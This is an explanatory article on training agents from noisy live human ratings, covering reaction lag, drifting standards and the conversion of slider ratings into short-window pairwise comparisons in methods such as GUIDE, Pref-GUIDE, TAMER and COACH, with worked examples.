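# Learning from noisy human feedback by comparing an agent's behaviour over short time windows

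## How agents learn from human reactions, and how those reactions go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a computer program using people's judgments of its behaviour, which replace or supplement a hand-written measure of success. Researchers use it where success is easy to recognise but hard to put into a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. A formula for either task would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula often leads to behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted.

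A person rating a program as it learns reacts late, changes standards as the session goes on, and often gives ratings that differ too little to mean anything. One remedy is to compare two moments a few seconds apart and record only which one the person rated higher. Ji and Chen (2025) tried this in *Pref-GUIDE*, using ratings from 50 people who had watched programs learn three simple games.

### Agent, policy, reward and reward model

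One of the games, Find Treasure, takes place in a maze seen from above. The picture is mostly black at first, and the maze appears as the agent, the program playing the game, moves through it. At each step the agent receives an image of everything it has uncovered so far and chooses a point to go to next, and a simple route planner takes it there. The agent's policy, the rule that turns what it sees into what it does, is a neural network, and training the agent means adjusting that network.

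After each step, the agent receives a number called the reward, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) set the reward in Find Treasure at +10 for reaching the treasure and −1 for every step, and limited each attempt to 15 seconds. An agent that never finds the treasure gets the same reward from the game, −1 at every step, whether it searches the maze sensibly or paces in a corner.

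A person can tell a good move from a bad one at once. In GUIDE, the training system that Zhang and colleagues built, a person (the evaluator) watches the agent and rates it by moving a mouse cursor up or down a scale from −1 for bad to 1 for good. GUIDE adds the rating to the game's reward at each step, so a foolish turn lowers the total immediately and a promising one raises it. The evaluator need not be good at the game. In Pratt School of Engineering's *Training AI through Human Interactions Instead of Datasets* (2024), Boyuan Chen, whose laboratory at Duke University developed both GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE, compares evaluators to sports coaches, many of whom have guided champions without having been champions themselves.

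People get tired, and an agent usually needs far more practice than anyone will sit through. Researchers therefore train a second network, the reward model, to score behaviour as the evaluator would. After the evaluator leaves, the agent keeps learning from the reward model's scores. Any mistake in the reward model then directly affects the policy, and nobody is there to correct it.

### Live ratings and comparisons between clips

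Human judgments can reach a reward model in two forms. The first is live ratings, which an evaluator gives one number at a time while the agent acts. Older systems accepted only three ratings (good, neutral and bad), which the evaluator gave by pressing a button or key. GUIDE uses a sliding scale that allows ratings in between, and it records a value at every step without requiring a click.

The alternative is to show the evaluator two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. Christiano and colleagues did this with clips of one to two seconds, taken from Atari games and simulated robots. Evaluators could choose either clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. They took three to five seconds per answer on average. Each task needed between several hundred and several thousand answers, which took a person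 30 minutes to five hours.

Comparisons are more consistent than ratings. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a rating of a single clip has no reference point, so the evaluator has to remember what a 0.4 meant five minutes ago. In a comparison, each clip is the reference point for the other. However, one comparison carries little information, and a reward model trained on too few may base its scores on some accidental feature of the clips. Comparisons are also awkward to collect live, because the evaluator must stop watching the agent to look at a pair of recordings, and someone must have made suitable recordings beforehand.

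Pref-GUIDE is an attempt to have both. The evaluator gives ordinary live ratings, and the computer turns them into comparisons afterwards.

### From comparisons to scores

A comparison yields a winner, whereas a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a number for each piece of behaviour. The usual link between them is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every clip has a hidden score r, and that the probability of preferring clip A to clip B depends only on the difference between their scores:

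P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

The sign ≻ means "preferred to". Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The difference is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the probability that the evaluator prefers A is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Chess ratings work similarly, using the gap between two players' points to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

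Adding 10 to both scores would change none of these probabilities, so comparisons determine the difference between two clips' scores but not the level of either. This is useful for a method meant to cope with shifting standards, because an evaluator doesn't hold the level steady.

To train the reward model, researchers write each comparison as a label y: 1 if the evaluator preferred A, 0 if the evaluator preferred B, and 0.5 for no preference. They then adjust the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss, summed over all pairs:

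L = −Σ [ y log P(A ≻ B) + (1 − y) log P(B ≻ A) ]

In the example above, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the evaluator preferred A and 1.31 if the evaluator preferred B. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. A label of 0.5 pulls the scores together, because the loss is then lowest when they are equal.

The model already allows for some inconsistency. It predicts that evaluators will often disagree with its scores when two clips have similar scores, and seldom when the scores are far apart. It does not account for someone pressing the wrong key on an easy pair, and the loss for such a slip grows with the gap between the scores. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by assuming a 10% chance that any given answer is random. This keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95 however large the gap, so no single slip can add more than about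 3 to the loss.

### Lag, drift, ambiguity and inattention

Lag is the time between a behaviour and the reaction to it. When an agent turns into a dead end, the evaluator needs time to notice, decide on a rating and move the cursor down. By then the agent may have turned round, so the low rating is applied to the correction instead of the mistake. To compensate, Zhang and colleagues shifted all ratings back by one or two seconds, depending on the game.

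Drift is a slow change in the evaluator's standard. In the first minutes of Find Treasure, an agent that wanders into unexplored corridors is doing well, and the evaluator rates it highly. Eight minutes later, the evaluator rates the same wandering negatively because they now expect the agent to make for the treasure. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe a related habit. Trainers may praise a small improvement warmly when it first appears, then stop praising it once the agent does it regularly.

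Ji and Chen looked for drift in the ratings themselves. They passed the clips through an image-recognition network, which gave similar codes to clips with similar content, and plotted the codes on a flat map coloured by rating. For most of the 50 evaluators, neighbouring points had different colours, a sign that they had rated similar clips inconsistently. The pattern was less clear in the bowling game. They then picked eight clips per game from one evaluator's session and paired each with its nearest neighbour on the map that was at least 100 time steps away. Many of these pairs looked nearly identical but had very different ratings.

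The patchwork of colours in the maps is good evidence of inconsistent ratings but weaker evidence of drift, because an evaluator who moved the cursor carelessly throughout the session would produce the same pattern. Drift would be clearer if ratings of similar clips moved in one direction during the session, but the maps do not show time.

Two ratings are ambiguous when they differ by too little to express a preference. Suppose an evaluator leaves the cursor at 0.42 for one clip and at 0.45 for the next. The gap is 1.5% of the full scale and may reflect only a slight movement of the wrist. A computer that only checks which number is larger will still record a preference for the second clip, and will treat it as being as certain as if the ratings had been −0.8 and 0.9.

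Evaluators' attention also lapses. With buttons, an evaluator who glances at a phone leaves a visible gap of a few seconds in the record. GUIDE reads the cursor at every step, so it keeps recording ratings while the evaluator is distracted, all equal to the value where the cursor stopped. Fatigue and boredom make lapses more likely late in a session, and some people are more prone to them than others.

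*Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) reports an experiment that separately varied how often a trainer gave advice and how consistent the advice was. Greater consistency raised the agent's total reward significantly, while more frequent advice made little difference. When consistency was poor, more advice even lowered the reward slightly. The trainer recommended actions rather than rating them, so the result applies to ratings only by analogy, but it suggests that more feedback from an inconsistent evaluator may help very little.

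### GUIDE and its data

Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults for GUIDE, a large number for this kind of research, where most studies had used fewer than ten people and often the designers themselves. The participants had no training in the games or the algorithms. The researchers told them only to assess how well the agent was doing. There were three games:

| Game | What the agent does | The game's own reward |
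|---|---|---|
| Bowling | Chooses where to start the ball, when to steer it and in which direction | Number of pins hit, after each of ten rolls |
| Find Treasure | Searches a partly hidden maze | +10 for the treasure, −1 per step |
| Hide and Seek | Chases a hider that follows fixed rules and moves away when the seeker comes near | +10 for a catch, −1 per step |

The data Ji and Chen reused contain five minutes of ratings per evaluator for Bowling and ten minutes for each of the two maze games. Each rating applies to a clip of three consecutive images with the agent's actions. Ten ratings cover about five seconds, so each evaluator gave roughly 600 ratings in Bowling and 1,200 in each maze game.

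After the ratings end, GUIDE trains the agent with a reward model that directly imitates them. The model is a network that takes in what the agent saw and did, predicts the number the evaluator would have given, and learns by reducing its prediction error. On the two maze games, agents reached success rates up to 30% higher than the same learning algorithm did without human ratings, but in Bowling the advantage was slight.

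### Why imitating the ratings can fail

Imitation relies on the evaluator's rating being a fixed function of what the agent sees and does, which is no longer true when the ratings drift. If the same clip received +0.6 early on and −0.4 later, no function of the clip can return both numbers, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, 0.1.

Averaging would do little harm if it lowered all behaviour equally. But an agent that is learning does different things at different times, and so each behaviour gets most of its ratings under a different standard. Take an invented session in Find Treasure with 200 ratings:

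| | Wandering | Heading for the treasure |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 90 clips, rated +0.6 | 10 clips, rated +0.9 |
| Second half | 10 clips, rated −0.3 | 90 clips, rated +0.4 |
| Average over the session | +0.51 | +0.45 |

In both halves the evaluator rated heading for the treasure above wandering. A network that imitates the ratings ranks them the other way round, because most of the ratings for wandering were given while the evaluator was still easy to please. An agent trained on that network would learn to wander. Zhang and colleagues set aside one attempt in five to check that their network was not just memorising, but this check cannot catch the error if those attempts were rated under the same mixture of early and late standards.

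The consequences also last much longer than the session. In Ji and Chen's experiments, the agents trained on the reward model for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the maze games, three to five times as long as anyone had watched them.

Comparisons made within either half of the invented session would have come out right, since 0.9 is more than 0.6 and 0.4 is more than −0.3. To get from raw ratings to comparisons that a reward model can safely learn from takes several steps:

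1. Match each reaction to the behaviour it was about.
2. Form comparisons between clips a few seconds apart.
3. Choose how long a clip should be, and divide credit among the moments within it.
4. Decide what to do with pairs that are too close to call.
5. Find and remove wrong labels.
6. Combine the judgments of several people.
7. Check how much useful signal was lost on the way.

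## Matching each reaction to the behaviour it was about

When an evaluator moves the cursor down, the computer records the time of the movement but not the behaviour that prompted it. To find that behaviour, the computer has to count back from the movement by an assumed lag. Lags differ between people and from one moment to the next, so the correction needs an estimate of the typical lag and of how much it varies.

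Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, wrote that reactions are harder to match to actions in faster tasks. An evaluator can react to each action before the next if the agent acts once every several seconds, but if it acts several times a second, a reaction could refer to any of the last few actions. Even then, there are only a few actions to consider, because an attentive evaluator thinks about where an action will lead and can object as soon as the agent turns towards a dead end. A reward that arrives only at the end of a game, by contrast, could be due to any move since the start.

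### Spreading each reaction over recent moments

TAMER, the training system that Knox and Stone built, divides a reaction among recent steps according to how likely each one is to have prompted it. The researcher chooses a probability density f for the lag, which is a curve whose area between two values gives the chance that the lag falls between them. If a step lasted from time t_s to time t_e and the reaction came at time t_f, the step's credit is

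c = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = t_f − t_e to x = t_f − t_s

Suppose each step lasts half a second, the reaction arrives just as a step ends, and all lags from 0.2 to 1.0 seconds are equally likely. The density over that range is 1/0.8 = 1.25. The latest step covers lags from 0 to 0.5 seconds, but only those above 0.2 are possible, so it gets 0.3 × 1.25 = 37.5% of the credit. The step before it covers lags from 0.5 to 1.0 seconds and gets the other 62.5%.

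Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, extended the system to neural networks that learn from images, and chose a much wider uniform density, from 0.2 to 4 seconds. An earlier paper by Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, shows a gamma density, which rises to an early peak and then tails off. If its second parameter, 0.28, is a scale in seconds, the average lag is 0.56 seconds. The three densities divide the same reaction very differently:

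| Time before the reaction | Uniform, 0.2 to 1.0 s | Uniform, 0.2 to 4 s | Gamma (2.0, 0.28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 s | 37.5% | 7.9% | 53% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 s | 62.5% | 13.2% | 34% |
| 1.0 to 1.5 s | 0 | 13.2% | 10% |
| Each half-second from 1.5 to 4 s | 0 | 13.2% | 3% in total |

According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), TAMER's treatment of lag drew on experiments that timed people's responses as they searched a display. People took longer when there were more items to search. An evaluator probably also reacts more slowly when there is more on the screen, and a single probability density for the delay can't account for that.

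TAMER and Deep TAMER use the credit in different ways. In TAMER it multiplies the rating. With the 0.2-to-1.0-second density, a button press worth +1 adds 0.375 to the label of the latest step and 0.625 to the label of the one before. Contributions from several presses add up, so two quick presses count as stronger praise. In Deep TAMER, every step within range gets the full rating as its target, and the credit sets how much an error on that step matters:

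loss = c × (predicted rating − actual rating)²

With a slider that records a rating at every step, both methods give each step the same label, a weighted average of the ratings that followed it. A wide density therefore blurs the ratings. If an evaluator holds the cursor at +0.4, drops it to −0.8 for one second and then returns it to +0.4, a density from 0.2 to 1.0 seconds gives one step the full −0.8 and its neighbours −0.35 and −0.05. With a density from 0.2 to 4 seconds, the lowest label is +0.08, and six steps in a row share it. The strong criticism is now recorded as mild praise, and the labels no longer show which part of those three seconds it was about.

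The wide density was good enough for Atari Bowling, where Warnell and colleagues found that 15 minutes of feedback often produced an agent that outscored the person who trained it. Their evaluators gave separate reactions instead of holding a slider. The agent only had to learn which action would please the evaluator most, which requires less precise timing than ranking moments a few seconds apart.

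### Shifting every rating by one constant

GUIDE shifted the ratings by two seconds in Bowling and one second in the two maze games, or four steps and two steps at two ratings per second. Zhang and colleagues considered a constant lag reasonable when the evaluator rates by moving a cursor continuously. They tried the games themselves and chose the shifts that best lined up their ratings with the behaviour they had meant to rate. They applied these values to all 50 evaluators, although they noted that lag differs between people and between games. Elsewhere the paper describes a single delay for all its studies, which does not match the two values it reports.

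A shift preserves contrast. The −0.8 in the example moves to an earlier step but stays at −0.8. However, a shift also assigns the whole rating to one step, which will be the wrong one if the evaluator happens to take 1.5 seconds to react. Spreading the rating over several steps guards against this error but weakens every judgment, including those a shift would have placed correctly.

Zhang and colleagues compared GUIDE with their own adaptation of Deep TAMER. They kept the lag range of 0.2 to 4 seconds for Bowling and shortened it to 0.2 to 1 second for the maze games. In Bowling, the two methods used roughly the same timing, since the middle of the range was 2.1 seconds and GUIDE's shift was 2 seconds. In the maze games, the middle of the range was 0.6 seconds, but GUIDE's shift was 1 second, the longest lag the Deep TAMER agents allowed for. If one second was right, those agents attributed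 nearly every reaction to behaviour that came after its real cause. Poor timing might explain part of GUIDE's large lead over them, although GUIDE also used the game's own reward.

### Keeping a fading record of recent actions

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, combined a fixed delay with a record that fades. Their system, COACH, first goes back d steps to allow for reaction time, which they put at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. It then applies the reaction to the action at that point and, more weakly, to the actions before it. After each step, two updates take place:

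e ← λe + ∇ log π(a | s), where s and a are the situation and action from d steps ago

θ ← θ + α f e

Here θ stands for the settings of the policy π, f for the feedback and α for the size of the adjustment. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the settings that would make the action more likely. The record e, an eligibility trace, accumulates these changes and is multiplied by λ at every step. With λ = 0.5, the action from d steps ago has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.5, and the one before that 0.25. Praise makes these actions more likely in proportion to their weights, and criticism makes them less likely. The system keeps several traces that fade at different rates, and the evaluator chooses between them, so one reaction can cover a single action or a longer sequence.

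COACH suits live training of machines that make decisions quickly. MacGlashan and colleagues used it to teach five behaviours to a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so a typical lag in the trainer's reaction covered 6 to 24 decisions. But each reaction updates the policy directly, so the method doesn't produce labels for particular clips. Comparing clips afterwards would still require working out when the behaviour each reaction was about happened.

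The design also rests on a different idea of what feedback means. TAMER treats a reaction as a fixed verdict on an action in a given situation. MacGlashan and colleagues argued that people judge an action against what the agent usually does. The technical name for this quantity is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the total future reward expected after taking action a in situation s, and V is the total expected if the agent acts as usual. The advantage is Q − V, so an action worth 6 has an advantage of +2 for an agent that usually gets 4, and −2 for an agent that usually gets 8. Feedback on the same action therefore changes from praise to criticism as the agent improves.

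To test this, people recruited online trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. On the first two attempts, some dogs walked straight through the green squares, some took a safe but roundabout route, and others took the best route. On the third attempt, every dog took the roundabout route. People rated each step from −50 to 50. The first step of the third attempt received an average rating of +9.8 when the dog had previously walked through the green squares, −18.3 when it had taken the roundabout route, and −10.8 when it had taken the best route.

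People rated the same step differently depending on what the dog had done before. The ratings do not match the advantage exactly, because dogs that repeated their usual route got the lowest average rating even though their advantage was about zero. Perhaps people were punishing the failure to improve. Either way, some of the drift in a session comes from the evaluator noticing the agent's progress. Comparing moments a few seconds apart removes much of this effect, because the agent's habits hardly change in that time.

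### Late and missing reactions in simulated training

With human evaluators, it is hard to separate the effects of lag from other differences between them. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) used a program as the evaluator instead. In one task, an agent had to find a goal five steps away in an 8 × 8 maze. The program gave +1 when the agent moved closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. It delivered 30% of its reactions immediately, 60% one step late and 10% two steps late. The researchers could also make it skip reactions or stop giving them after 30 attempts.

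They compared four learners. One used only the maze's reward, and a second added the feedback to that reward without correcting for lag. The third, Deep TAMER, learned only from the feedback. The fourth, their own DQN-TAMER, kept separate estimates of the maze's reward and the evaluator's feedback and combined them when choosing an action, giving the feedback less weight as training went on.

Adding the feedback to the reward helped when the feedback arrived on time. With a delay of only one or two steps, the agent did about as well as one that received no feedback. In a maze this small, a late −1 is often applied to the move that corrected the mistake. GUIDE also adds ratings to the game's reward, so this result suggests that its constant shift matters.

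Missing reactions slowed all the learners that used feedback and affected Deep TAMER most. Deep TAMER also stopped improving once the feedback ended, whereas DQN-TAMER kept learning from the maze's own reward. Li and colleagues note that real evaluators in TAMER studies gave plenty of feedback early on but very little later. TAMER makes no update when no reaction arrives, because the evaluator may just have looked away.

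Arakawa and colleagues deliberately gave DQN-TAMER and Deep TAMER the wrong distribution of delays, treating delays of zero, one and two steps as equally likely. DQN-TAMER still did best, and they concluded that a rough guess about the delay is enough. But their guess was not very rough, since it put the average delay at 1 step when the true average was 0.8, and it covered every delay that could occur. The experiment does not show what happens when real delays fall outside the assumed range, as they may have in GUIDE's comparison with Deep TAMER.

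### Learning from takeovers without locating the lag

In some robot training, a person watches and takes control when the robot is about to fail. This takeover is also a reaction, and it can come late. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently people time takeovers. They collected 100 videos of robots failing at 52 handling tasks and asked two operators to watch each video five times, marking when they would step in.

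More than half of the operators' marks differed by over 10 frames, a third of a second, between viewings of the same footage. For the less consistent operator, 39% differed by 20 to 50 frames and 13% by more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds. Two people are a small sample, and deciding when a failure is serious enough to step in is a vaguer task than reacting to a wrong turn. Even so, differences in the robot's behaviour cannot explain the spread, because the footage was identical each time.

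GAINS does not estimate the lag. The step before a takeover always gets a penalty of −1, and a completed task earns +10. The robot learns the distribution of possible total rewards for each action, while most systems learn only the average. If an action led to success half the time and to a takeover and failure the other half, an ordinary system would value it at about 4.5, a result that never occurs, whereas GAINS would keep both outcomes. The robot compares several candidate actions and takes the one whose poorer outcomes are least bad.

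This method reached a 94% success rate on a simulated box-arranging task. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report this as a 44% improvement over RLIF, an earlier system that learned from takeovers using only averages. Replacing the distribution with an average clearly lowered success, but removing an unrelated adjustment, which gave the rare +10 rewards more influence on learning, also lowered it, by 30.7%. No experiment varied only the timing of the takeovers, so the evidence that GAINS copes with inconsistent timing is indirect.

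The method also solves a different problem from Pref-GUIDE. A robot can learn that an action sometimes leads to a takeover without knowing exactly which moment alarmed the operator, if it tries the action often enough. Pref-GUIDE compares two specific clips, and to choose them the computer has to decide how long after a behaviour to expect the reaction to it.

### Why comparing nearby moments does not cure lag

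When two ratings come from the same few seconds, subtracting one from the other cancels a change in the evaluator's standard, because the change affects both equally. Subtraction cannot correct for lag in the evaluator's reactions, which attaches ratings to the wrong clips.

A one-second error takes up a fifth of a five-second window. In this invented example, each clip lasts a second and every rating arrives one second late:

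| Time | What the agent does | Rating the evaluator meant | Rating recorded for the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 s | Searches | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 1 to 2 s | Searches | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 2 to 3 s | Enters a dead end | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 3 to 4 s | Turns back | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| 4 to 5 s | Takes an open corridor | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Five clips make ten pairs, and in eight of them the evaluator actually preferred one clip to the other. In the recorded ratings, three of those eight pairs are in the right order, three are reversed, and two are tied. A reward model trained on these comparisons would learn that entering a dead end is better than turning back. If the evaluator had reacted on time but rated every clip 0.3 lower, all eight pairs would have been in the right order.

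Correcting for the average lag fixes this example but does not remove the variation around the average. If lags range evenly from 0.2 to 1.0 seconds and are independent of each other, two ratings half a second apart will refer to moments in the opposite order about 7% of the time, because the first reaction was quick and the second slow. If lags range from 0.2 to 4 seconds, this happens 38% of the time for ratings half a second apart and 11% for ratings two seconds apart. Assuming independence is pessimistic, since someone who is slow at one moment is probably still slow half a second later. But two ratings closer together than the spread of the lags cannot be ordered reliably, however different the ratings are. For an operator as inconsistent as the second one in the GAINS test, the largest timing differences would take up most of a five-second window.

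### Measuring lag and recognising a wrong setting

In GUIDE, each evaluator took a reflex test, clicking as soon as a yellow screen turned green. Evaluators with faster reflexes tended to train better agents in Hide and Seek, and Zhang and colleagues suggested that these evaluators' ratings matched the agent's behaviour more closely. That is plausible, but people with fast reflexes may also follow a fast game better. The statistics also need some caution, because the paper gives a correlation of 7.522 between overall test results and agents' performance, and a correlation cannot exceed 1.

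A reflex test will underestimate lag, because judging a move takes longer than noticing a change of colour. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes a brain response to mistakes that has a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event and a positive peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds. So if an evaluator's rating arrives one or two seconds after a mistake, most of the lag probably comes from deciding what the mistake means and moving the hand.

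Researchers could adapt the replay test in GAINS to measure lag more directly. The evaluator watches recordings that contain obvious events at known times, such as an agent entering a dead end, and rates them as if they were live. Each recording appears several times, mixed with others so that the evaluator cannot easily anticipate the event. The lag is the time from the event to the first movement of the cursor. The median lag is the shift for that person, and the spread of lags determines the smallest gap between clips worth comparing. For someone whose lags mostly fall between 0.7 and 1.5 seconds, with a median of 1.0, the shift would be one second, and comparisons between clips less than about 0.8 seconds apart would be doubtful. The recordings should come from the same game the agent is learning, since GUIDE's settings differed by a factor of two between games.

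Researchers who have only the ratings from a finished session can find similar mistakes in it and average the ratings around them. If the ratings have been shifted by the right amount, the average should start to fall at the moment of the mistake. If it starts to fall later, the shift is too small, and the reward model will tend to score recoveries below the mistakes they corrected. If it starts to fall earlier, the shift is probably too large, and harmless behaviour before the mistake gets low ratings. An early fall can also mean that the evaluator saw the mistake coming, so this test works best with mistakes that nobody could predict.

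Another check is to train the reward model with several different shifts and see which one best predicts the ratings on attempts kept out of training. This works poorly when the evaluator moves the cursor slowly, because neighbouring steps then have almost the same rating and a half-second error in the shift barely affects prediction accuracy. It also cannot fairly compare a constant shift with a wide density, because averaging over four seconds makes the labels smoother and therefore easier to predict, but also erases the differences needed to compare behaviours.

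## Turning ratings into comparisons within a few seconds

After correcting for lag, the computer has a time-ordered list of clips, each rated between −1 and 1. GUIDE trained a network to predict those ratings. Ji and Chen changed only what happens after GUIDE's live session, when the evaluator has left. Their method for a single evaluator, Pref-GUIDE Individual, converts the ratings into comparisons between clips at most 4.5 seconds apart and trains the reward model on those comparisons.

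### From ten ratings to 45 comparisons

The computer starts with the first ten clips of the session. At two ratings per second, this window covers about five seconds. Pairing every clip in the window with every other makes 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and the computer labels each pair by the difference between its two ratings:

- 1 if the earlier clip's rating is higher by at least 0.1
- 0 if the later clip's rating is higher by at least 0.1
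- 0.5 if the ratings differ by less than 0.1

The tie threshold of 0.1 is 5% of the range from −1 to 1. A label of 0.5 trains the model to give both clips similar scores. The window then moves forward by one clip, to clips 2 to 11, and the computer labels another 45 pairs. A Bowling session with 600 ratings has 591 windows and produces 26,595 labels, while a maze session with 1,200 ratings produces 53,595.

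A network then learns from these labels using the Bradley-Terry loss. Ji and Chen trained a separate network for each evaluator, so the method never compares one person's ratings with another's.

A window of five clips is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the evaluator gives clips A to E the ratings 0.10, 0.15, 0.40, 0.35 and −0.20. Each cell below shows which clip of the pair the computer records as better:

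| | B (0.15) | C (0.40) | D (0.35) | E (−0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.10) | tie | C | D | A |
| B (0.15) | | C | D | B |
| C (0.40) | | | tie | C |
| D (0.35) | | | | D |

The ten pairs give eight preferences and two ties. A reward model that fits them scores C and D highest and about equal, A and B lower, and E lowest. The labels don't record the size of each difference, so C's 0.60 lead over E and D's 0.20 lead over B both count as full preferences.

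If the evaluator had been stricter and rated every clip 0.5 lower, the ratings would be −0.40, −0.35, −0.10, −0.15 and −0.70, but the table would be the same.

### Why subtraction removes drift

A simple model of a rating f has three parts:

f = q + d + e

Here q is the clip's quality by a fixed standard, d is how lenient the evaluator is at that moment, and e is a random error, such as a slip of the hand. The difference between two ratings is then

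f(A) − f(B) = [q(A) − q(B)] + [d(A) − d(B)] + [e(A) − e(B)]

Only the quality difference is useful. The drift difference depends on the time between the clips. Suppose the evaluator becomes steadily stricter over a ten-minute session, by a total of 1 point, or half the scale. If two clips are 4.5 seconds apart, drift lowers the later rating by 4.5/600 = 0.0075, less than a tenth of the tie threshold. If they are five minutes apart, drift lowers it by 0.5, so a later clip that is better by 0.3 is rated 0.2 lower.

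Standards can also change suddenly. Halfway through a maze session, the evaluator might decide that the agent should be doing better by now and rate everything after that 0.5 lower. Only nine windows would include clips from both sides of the change, and 165 of the 53,595 comparisons, about 0.3%, would pair a clip from before it with one from after. If the computer compared every clip in the session with every other, half of the comparisons would do so.

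It doesn't matter whether the drift comes from tiredness or from the agent's progress, as long as it affects both clips equally. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods that change an agent's reward during training, treats guidance from human trainers as a special case because the change comes from outside the learning system.

Drift that affects some behaviours more than others is harder to remove. Comparisons stayed correct despite such drift in the invented Find Treasure session only because heading for the treasure was better in both halves. Suppose an evaluator first prefers exploring a new corridor to retracing a known one, when the agent has explored little of the maze, and later prefers the reverse because the known corridor leads to the treasure. Comparisons within short windows will record both preferences. If the reward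 model's inputs don't distinguish the two situations, it will receive contradictory labels, and shortening the window won't help.

Comparisons are also lost when ratings reach either end of the scale. If the evaluator in the five-clip example were more lenient by 0.85, clips B, C and D would all reach the maximum of 1, and A would be at 0.95. Four of the eight preferences would become ties. An evaluator who leaves the cursor near the top of the scale whenever the agent is doing well therefore provides few comparisons between good and better behaviour.

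### Evidence from other kinds of rating

People's standards drift even when they aren't watching an agent learn. *Generating Labels for Regression of Subjective Constructs using Triplet Embeddings* (2019) describes an experiment in which people rated the intensity of a green colour as it changed. The researchers knew the true intensity, so they could see the errors. The ratings had biases that changed over time, and people interpreted the scale differently. They also reacted at varying speeds, overshot when the colour changed quickly, and kept making corrections when it didn't change.

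Subtraction handles slow biases but not overshooting, which can start and end within a single window. If an evaluator pushes the cursor up to 0.7 for a good move and then settles at 0.5 while the agent continues in the same way, the computer records a preference for the earlier clip, even though the evaluator was only correcting the overshoot.

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) shows how subtraction can change a study's conclusion. People rated research ideas in two waves, and the rating of a control idea that stayed the same rose by 0.44 points between them. In the second wave, the researchers chose new AI ideas using the criteria people had applied in the first, and these scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier AI ideas. The researchers then subtracted each participant's change on the control idea from their change on the AI ideas. The average difference was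 −0.156, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.766 to 0.454, so there was no sign of real improvement.

Pref-GUIDE relies on the evaluator applying nearly the same standard to two neighbouring clips. This lets it use each clip as the control for the other, instead of having the evaluator repeatedly rate a separate control clip.

Emotion researchers use comparisons for similar reasons. *Emotions as Ambiguity-aware Ordinal Representations* (2025) argues that people struggle to place what they feel on a fixed scale, and that relative labels improve consistency and agreement between raters. *LaScA* (2026), a method for predicting changes in emotion, compares only consecutive stretches of time and drops pairs whose relative change is too small. Pref-GUIDE, by contrast, also compares clips that aren't next to each other and keeps small differences as ties.

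Subtracting one rating from another makes random errors larger. If the errors in two ratings are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.14. If the errors are also normally distributed, two clips whose quality differs by 0.2 will have their ratings in the wrong order about 8% of the time. For clips that differ by 0.05, the figure is 36%, which is why the method needs a tie threshold as well as a window. A slider reduces the problem somewhat, because an evaluator who holds the cursor slightly too high probably does so for several seconds, and an error that two ratings share cancels out.

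### How often the algorithm uses each pair

The window moves forward one clip at a time, so the same pair can appear in several windows. Clips 20 and 21 appear together in the nine windows that start at clips 12 through 20. Clips 20 and 29 appear together only in the window that starts at clip 20. Away from the ends of the session, a pair of clips k steps apart appears in 10 − k windows.

Ji and Chen's published algorithm adds a label to the dataset each time it compares a pair of clips. In set notation, a repeated label would count once, but a program that appends labels to a list keeps every copy, so a pair with nine copies counts nine times in the loss. When every copy is kept, pairs of neighbouring clips make up 20% of all comparisons, and pairs 4.5 seconds apart make up only 2%. More than half of the comparisons are between clips at most 1.5 seconds apart.

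Ji and Chen do not discuss this weighting, and there are reasons to doubt that it helps. Drift is already negligible at 4.5 seconds, so emphasising closer pairs removes hardly any more of it. Neighbouring clips also tend to show similar behaviour, so random errors can more easily outweigh the real difference between them, and they are the pairs most likely to be in the wrong order when the evaluator's lag varies.

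The easiest correction is to store each pair once. A maze session then has 10,755 comparisons, and the average gap between clips rises from 1.8 to 2.5 seconds. Dividing each pair's loss by its number of copies has the same effect. Neither change requires more work from the evaluator, and testing them would show whether the published results depend on the weighting.

Ji and Chen describe the reuse of ratings as an advantage because each rating produces many training examples. A clip in the middle of the session takes part in 90 comparisons, with 18 different clips. But the 53,595 labels come from only 1,200 ratings, so they are far from independent. One slip by the evaluator can make up to 90 labels wrong, all in the same direction. Anyone testing the reward model should therefore hold out whole stretches of the session rather than random pairs. Random pairs would share many ratings with the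 training data, which could make the model look more accurate than it is.

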